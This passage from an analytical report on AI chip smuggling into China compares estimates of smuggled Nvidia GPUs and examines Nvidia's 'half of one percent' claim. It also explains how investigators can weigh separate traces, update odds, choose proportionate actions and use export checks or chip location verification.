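| H100-equivalents, 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, total | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing power. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model are A100s, which each have roughly a third of an H100's computing power, so Epoch converts the CNAS median for 2024 from 140,000 chips to 103,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's own mix for 2024 has fewer A100s. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100.

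Epoch's estimate for 2025 is 168,000 H100-equivalents higher than ChinaTalk's. A little over half of the difference comes from Epoch assuming more chips, and the rest from it assuming newer ones. Epoch estimates that Blackwell chips made up about half of that year's smuggling. The Supermicro charges, the Financial Times' reporting and the assumed mix of Megaspeed's missing chips all support a large Blackwell share, but two of these are still unproven allegations.

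The three estimates are best treated as successive versions of one model, so their overlapping intervals aren't independent confirmation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS median, and Epoch used the CNAS seller numbers. Epoch and ChinaTalk both used the Supermicro case, which alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, also gave Epoch feedback on its report.

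As a separate check, ChinaTalk estimated China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up legal imports (460,000), smuggled chips (452,000), Chinese-made chips (904,000) and chips used remotely (about 1 million). A companion article from ChinaTalk got the same total by estimating how much computing China's AI models need. The match is weak evidence for the smuggling figure, because the companion article assumed that the chips are in use only 20% of the time. At 30%, its total would be about 1.9 million, which is less than the three lawful or mostly lawful sources add up to without any smuggled chips.

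### Nvidia's half of one percent

Nvidia says the trade hardly matters. In October 2026, a spokesperson responded to Lava's discovery of B300s at Chinese internet addresses by telling Tom's Hardware that diversion came to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". The spokesperson called this tiny compared with China's domestic computing power and mentioned "tens of millions of GPUs" in approved countries.

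The statement doesn't say what the half of one percent is a share of. The Russian article *Контрабанда пробила запреты США* (2026) took it to mean the installed base. Several totals are possible, and they give very different amounts.

| Possible denominator | Half of one percent |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, $216 billion | $1.1 billion |
| The 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025 | 35,000 chips |
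| 20 million GPUs, the least that "tens of millions" could mean | 100,000 chips |
| China's 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips | 4,500 H100-equivalents |

The revenue figure comes from The Next Web (2026), and the shipments are a disclosure by Nvidia that Epoch AI cites.

Nvidia's claim is best supported when smuggling is measured as a share of its revenue. Prosecutors have specified $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case, about $50 million in Hao Global's and more than $300 million in Lui's. These total about 0.4% of one year's revenue, although the shipments cover several years. Counting all $2.5 billion of OBON's purchases would raise the share above 1%.

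Nvidia's figure of half of one percent and Epoch's estimate can both be right, because Nvidia's covers court cases and Epoch's covers all smuggling, including what nobody has detected. If Epoch is anywhere near right, smugglers divert much more than half of one percent of all AI chips. Epoch's median of 466,000 chips is almost 7% of the 7 million shipped, and even its lower bound of 211,000 is 3%.

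Smuggled chips could be too small a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales to affect its revenue and still matter a great deal to a Chinese developer. Half of one percent of 7 million chips is 35,000, nearly four times the top of Unemployment Labs' best estimates for the six Chinese models with Blackwell patterns in their weights. Nvidia's comparison with China's domestic computing is weaker still, since Epoch's median estimate is nearly three-quarters of ChinaTalk's figure for all Chinese-made chips.

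In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Representative Gregory Meeks says Huang acknowledged under oath on 1 December 2026 that some chips had been diverted (The Korea Times, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026). The session was closed, and Meeks did not report a number. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports Huang's defence that Nvidia didn't know. If so, Nvidia is poorly placed to estimate how much diversion the courts have missed.

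### Smuggling in 2026

There seems to be no comparable estimate for 2026 yet, and both of Epoch's methods would be harder to use. Charges usually come a year or more after the shipments, so a list of cases from 2026 would be very incomplete. Taiwan's August indictment of nine people covers 74 Blackwell servers worth nearly $40 million, according to The Business Times. That is about 600 chips, some of which may have been shipped in 2025.

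Estimating smuggling by counting sellers has become harder because some H200s are now in China under licence. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold none by 24 February, so H200s on sale in China before then were almost certainly smuggled. By the autumn, a seller with H200s might have bought them from a licensed importer. An estimate for late 2026 would have to rely mainly on Blackwell chips, or include some H200s that were legal under US rules.

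H200 server prices in China have tripled, which gives smugglers a stronger incentive but also suggests that fewer chips are getting through than buyers want. The price rise therefore doesn't show whether smuggling has grown. If smuggling in 2026 matched Epoch's estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, the total would reach about 1.1 million by the end of the year. But that would require other smugglers to have replaced the OBON route, which accounts for half of the computing power on Epoch's list.

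## Weighing separate traces and acting on a lead

An investigator usually has to combine several traces to establish whether a particular importer diverts chips, because no single kind of trace supports all five findings that an attribution needs. An estimate of total smuggling can't establish this for an individual importer.

| Trace | Which item | Where | When | Who holds it | Whether unauthorised |
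| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph or video | Server model; the chip only from a label or screen | Sometimes the country | No later than the upload | Rarely | Only by inference |
| Sale listing | The seller's claim | The seller's claim | Date of the offer | A seller or middleman | Only by inference |
| Satellite image | No, only how many chips a site could power | Exact site | Dates of construction | No | No |
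| Tender award | Often the exact model | Buyer's address, except for rentals | Date of the award | The end user | Strong if the buyer is blacklisted |
| Loan filing | Often a serial number | Stated site | By the filing date, if genuine | The borrower | Strong with the maker's sales record |
| Research paper | Often the exact model | Rarely | Before publication | The user, who may be renting | Little without a purchase date |
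| Job advert | Chip or software names | Sometimes the workplace | Date of the advert | The employer, perhaps as a tenant | No |
| Shipping record | Description, sometimes a part number | Declared destination | Date of shipment | The receiver, often a middleman | Depends on destination and licence |
| Company register | No | Registered office | Dates of ownership | The parent, unless a nominee holds the shares | Whether the headquarters test applies |
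| Exposed monitoring page | Exact model | Country of the internet address | Date of the visit | At most the network's owner | Only by inference |
| Model weights | A group of similar chips | No | Before the model's release | The developer, as user | No |

Traces combine best when they concern the same machine. For example, a serial number in the Shanghai loan papers matched a Dell sale in Singapore. In its September 2026 report, C4ADS used Chinese government records to examine purchases by universities, trade data to examine shipments through Southeast Asia, and corporate data to examine the ownership of Megaspeed. Together, these sources support the claim that restricted chips reach China by several routes. But they don't corroborate one another about any particular chip, and nothing in them links the universities' chips to the shipments.

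A large body of evidence can also answer a different question from the one under investigation. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military tenders from 2019 to 2025 and found 540 requests for specific models, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800. The tenders are good evidence of what the military wanted, but not of what it received.

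### Updating the odds

When several traces do bear on the same claim, a rule from probability theory gives their combined weight:

$$\text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} = \text{new odds}$$

The prior odds are the odds of diversion before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if diversion occurred than if it did not.

Suppose 1,000 companies import AI servers into a region and 20 of them divert chips. The prior odds that any one company is a diverter are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An investigator uses a test that flags 70% of diverters and 10% of the rest. The test might, for example, flag companies that have no visible place to run their servers. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7 and changes the odds to 1 to 7.

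| Independent flags | Diverters with that many | Other companies with that many | Chance of diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |
| Two | 9.8 | 9.8 | 50% |
| Three | 6.9 | 1.0 | 87.5% |

A test that catches 70% of diverters still flags seven innocent companies for every diverter, because innocent companies are so much more common. Requiring three flags removes nearly all the innocent companies but misses 13 of the 20 diverters.

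The table assumes that the investigator has run only the tests that produced flags. Passing a test is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of one third, because a diverter passes 30% of the time and another company 90%. A company that fails two tests and passes one has a 25% chance of being a diverter. If it fails one and passes two, the chance is 1.6%, which is lower than before the tests. An investigator who runs many tests and reports only the failures can make almost any company look guilty. But a search that could not have found anything doesn't count as a pass. Finding no record of a Hong Kong company's imports means little, because Hong Kong doesn't publish them.

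Nobody has measured these rates for real importers, and the answer is sensitive to them. If only five of the 1,000 companies were diverters, two flags would give a 20% chance instead of 50%. The chance would also be 20% with 20 diverters if the test flagged a fifth of innocent companies instead of a tenth. Investigators can at least estimate the false-alarm rate by applying the test to a random sample of ordinary importers. Court cases can't provide that estimate because they cover only companies that somebody already suspected.

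### When two flags have one source

The investigator can multiply likelihood ratios only if the flags are independent. Suppose a newspaper flags an importer because of a customs record, and a think tank then flags the same importer because of the newspaper article. The think tank would have flagged the importer whether or not it was diverting chips, so the second flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance of diversion stays at 12.5%.

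The overlap is often partial. The think tank might check the customs record for itself and drop the case if the newspaper had misread it. If the think tank confirms 90% of the newspaper's flags on diverters and 60% of those on innocent companies, its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the chance that the company is a diverter rises only to about 18%.

Flags from separate records can also share an innocent cause. A recently founded company may have no website, no trade history and an office at a formation agent's address. An investigator would find these facts in three different places, but all three are normal for a new company.

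The December 2025 report that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips relied on six unnamed people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling*. If each person was twice as likely to give their account if the story was true than if it was false, six independent accounts would have a combined likelihood ratio of 64, but the ratio would be only 2 if five of the people had heard the story from the sixth. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Weight fingerprints are useful because they don't depend on those people, although they can't show that the chips were smuggled.

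### A monitoring procedure

An investigator who follows the trade continuously can work in six steps:

1. Search on a schedule. Repeat the same searches of tenders, trade data, company filings and listings every week or month, and save each hit immediately. Repeated searches also reveal when a record disappears.
2. Sort the hits. Rank them by the chance of diversion, the number of chips, and how soon the goods or the evidence might move.
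3. Test innocent explanations. For each one, work out what records it should have left, then look for them.
4. Ask the company for its side, with enough detail and time for a proper answer.
5. Complete the archive. Store the original files, their hashes, the searches that found nothing, the company's reply and a log of each inference.
6. Publish the findings, refer them to an authority or supplier, or keep watching.

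For example, suppose a monthly search of Malaysian trade data turns up an eight-month-old company that has imported 50 eight-GPU B200 servers. The servers would need only about 0.8 MW of IT power, so they could be in a rented room, and satellite images won't help. If the company rents them out, there should be a lease, customers and probably job adverts for technicians. If it resells them within Malaysia, another company should be running them. If it is storing them, it should be able to show them. Records of exports to Hong Kong would make all three explanations less likely.

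Sorting needs written criteria, because people otherwise choose cases in different ways. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) found this problem among US government specialists who searched millions of shipping records, largely by hand, to choose foreign buyers for inspection. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months and another went back up to five years. Most did not know or use the official guidelines, and they kept no record of why they had chosen a shipment. The audit covered exports that might reach Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, so the handling of AI chips may be better, but an outside group could easily make the same mistakes.

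A company's reply is useful when it contains something the investigator can check. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte responded to the 2024 tender findings by saying they had complied with US law but would investigate further. Almost any server maker would say that, so it is very weak evidence. Lenovo gave The Wire China a more specific answer about the baseboards it sold to Hao Global, saying that the sale was domestic and that the customer had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Court documents support that account and don't suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

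### How much evidence each action needs

The evidence required should depend on the harm done if the suspicion is wrong. A simple rule is to act when

$$\text{odds of diversion} > \frac{\text{harm if the company is innocent}}{\text{benefit if it is a diverter}}$$

If asking a supplier about a server would do ten times as much good in a real case as harm in an innocent one, asking is justified once the odds of diversion exceed 1 to 10. A single flag in the invented screen is enough to reach those odds. If publicly accusing an innocent company does 20 times as much harm as exposing a diverter does good, the odds must exceed 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. Reasonable people will choose different ratios, and the thresholds below are not legal standards.

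| Action | Evidence that would justify it |
| --- | --- |
| Question to a supplier | One specific oddity that the supplier can check, such as a serial number in an unexpected country |
| Site inspection | Two independent flags, or one if the quantity is very large |
| Shipment hold | An identified consignment, and a buyer or destination that has failed a direct check |
| Public accusation | All five findings, with innocent explanations tested and the company's reply considered |

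Inspecting every company with one flag would take 112 visits to find 14 diverters. Inspecting only companies with two flags would take about 20 visits to find about 10.

A hold is more serious than an inspection because the goods lose value while they wait. If servers last five years, a $30 million consignment loses about $500,000 a month. In fiscal 2025 the US government detained 705 shipments and seized 232, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The two counts may not cover the same goods, but the gap suggests that officials release many of the shipments they stop. A supplier can delay its own delivery on less evidence than an official would need, if its contract allows.

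Three flags don't justify a public accusation, because an investigator who accused every company with three flags would be wrong about one in eight of them. A fourth independent flag would raise the chance of diversion to 98%, but it would still only be evidence that the company resembles diverters. An accusation should also rest on evidence about particular servers. Without that, an investigator can publish a narrower finding, such as that a borrower in Shanghai pledged a server with a certain serial number as collateral, and say what remains unknown.

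### What officials can check

Export-control officers can visit a foreign buyer and ask to see the goods, which most outside investigators can't do. The latest public count is from July, when BIS head Kessler told Congress that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials abroad and wanted 65 (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* identifies these officials as export-control officers. There were 12 a year earlier, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Kessler also said his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

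These officers check every kind of controlled product, not only AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and its officers abroad did about 88% of them. Spread over 25 officers, that would be about 65 checks each. Only 54 of the 1,840 took place before shipment, when a failed check can still keep the goods from leaving.

An officer can rate a check favourable, unfavourable or unverified. Unverified means the officer couldn't complete the check, for instance because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the business. Of the 676 checks the Inspector General's office examined, 80% were favourable, 6% unfavourable and 14% unverified. Specialists are supposed to nominate unverified parties for a public list, which outside investigators can search. They didn't always follow up as required, so a company's absence from the list is only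 weak evidence in its favour.

A favourable rating doesn't clear a company either, because a diverter may show inspectors dummy servers or machines it has not yet moved. If 95% of innocent companies and 40% of diverters passed inspection, passing would reduce a 50% chance of diversion only to about 30%.

Enforcement is also slow. The Inspector General's office says a case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close, so an investigator who refers a lead may hear nothing for a long time, even if the lead is good.

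### Sales records and informants

Suppliers can often answer a narrower question much faster. A server maker can look up a serial number and find the first buyer, the delivery address and the warranty start date. Later requests for repairs or support may show where the machine went. Distributors hold similar records for the next sale. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that these intermediaries face stronger verification requirements and that chip producers check that their products reach only authorised buyers.

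Nvidia dismissed the DeepSeek smuggling story but said it would investigate any credible tip, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*. A supplier can investigate a list of serial numbers much more easily than a story about phantom data centres in undisclosed countries.

Telling a supplier about a lead can also alert someone involved in the diversion, as the charges against Supermicro's co-founder suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports that an Nvidia employee has also been implicated in the affair, although Nvidia itself is not under investigation. Investigators should send questions to the compliance department rather than the salesperson who handled the account. If they suspect senior managers, they should go to the authorities first.

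Informants can explain what the records leave out, such as whether a sale was a front. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a $95 million fine, the amount BIS imposed on the software company Cadence in 2025, an informant would receive $9.5 million to $28.5 million. The bill would also guarantee confidentiality and bar employers from retaliating. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Julie Johnson questioned Kessler about the lack of existing protections, according to *Johnson in Committee* (Office of Congresswoman Julie Johnson, 2026).

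The reward would probably work best on employees of large American companies, which can pay large fines. Someone who exposed a shell company like Hao Global might get almost nothing, because such companies have few assets to collect. The bill would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which would be difficult without more staff.

### Location checks on chips

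Location verification aims to show where a chip is without sending anyone to look. Erich Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS smuggling estimate, describes one version in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The round-trip delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, as it does for internet addresses.

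Suppose a chip should be in Johor and the landmark server is in Singapore. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China.

A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, because busy networks and roundabout cable routes add delay. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in Johor, but it is poor at proving that one is in Shenzhen. A chip that doesn't reply could be in a box, broken or diverted. A location check also doesn't show who uses the chip, so it can't detect a Chinese tenant renting the machine remotely.

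The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

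The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The choice matters because an inventory system could amount to customers reporting their own stock. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. It judges location from communication delays and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU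 Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results to prove compliance in US government audits, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported and under 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise customers who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia may have some leverage, since cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

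A smuggler who takes a server has no reason to keep the software running, but if 400 GPUs at one site stop reporting in the same week, Nvidia has good reason to ask where they are. The software is therefore more useful for noticing that chips have left a data centre than for finding out where they went. It is little help against a front company that never installs the servers.

In August 2025 Nvidia objected to proposals for remote "kill switches", saying they would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a serious argument against a function that can disable a chip, but a weaker one against software that only reports on it. Such software still needs protection because it records where customers' hardware is. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also said that tracking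 was untested and possibly infeasible, an objection that is harder to maintain now that Nvidia is requiring some customers to use its own tool.

### The costs of investigating and publishing

An investigator can wrongly accuse a company even if every record is genuine. This could easily have happened with the INF Tech deal in Jakarta, which was reportedly lawful. After a false accusation, a small cloud company could lose its bank loans or its supply of chips before it has a chance to answer. Asking for a reply and publishing narrow findings reduce the risk of a false accusation, and prominent corrections limit the damage. Some risk remains, which is the main reason to set the threshold for accusations so high.

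Tracing can also lead investigators to suspect people because of their nationality or ancestry. Suppose 2% of 1,000 importers in Singapore are diverters, and 80% of the diverters have a director with a Chinese name, as do 40% of the other importers. A company flagged on this basis would have just under a 4% chance of being a diverter, and the flag would put 392 innocent companies under suspicion. It would also be legally irrelevant, since the headquarters test doesn't depend on the ancestry of a company's staff. Investigators can check the parent company directly and leave surnames out of the screen.

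Whole countries can come under suspicion in the same way. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new licence rules risk "vilifying an entire region". His Malaysian customers had passed background checks and now face another layer of compliance. Smugglers do use Malaysia, and Rudometkin accepts extra safeguards if they help get the product to the right people. Smuggling through Malaysia justifies checking buyers there, but it doesn't make a Malaysian address evidence against any one of them.

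Sources inside China may face much greater danger than the investigator. A contract that only five people have seen can identify the person who leaked it, even with the names removed. Chinese secrecy and data-security laws may apply even to someone who helps a foreign researcher search a database, and the confidentiality promised in the American whistleblower bill would not protect that person from the Chinese authorities. The safest course is to find the same fact in a public record and cite only that. If there is no such record, the investigator may have to describe the document loosely or leave it out, which would make the claim less convincing.

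Publishing a finding can also lead companies to remove the records behind it. If borrowers learn that journalists read serial numbers in loan filings, some may describe their servers less precisely next time. Saving the records before publication protects only the current case. An investigator could withhold the search method, but then nobody else could check the work. A reasonable compromise is to publish the evidence for each finding and share the full list of search terms only with reviewers who ask.

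When to publish depends on whether the goods are still moving. If servers are about to leave a warehouse, publishing could warn the people holding them, so the investigator should go to the authorities first and wait to publish. If the servers have been running in Shanghai for a year, waiting gains little. In either case, the investigator should set a publication date when making the referral, since an overworked agency may never reply.
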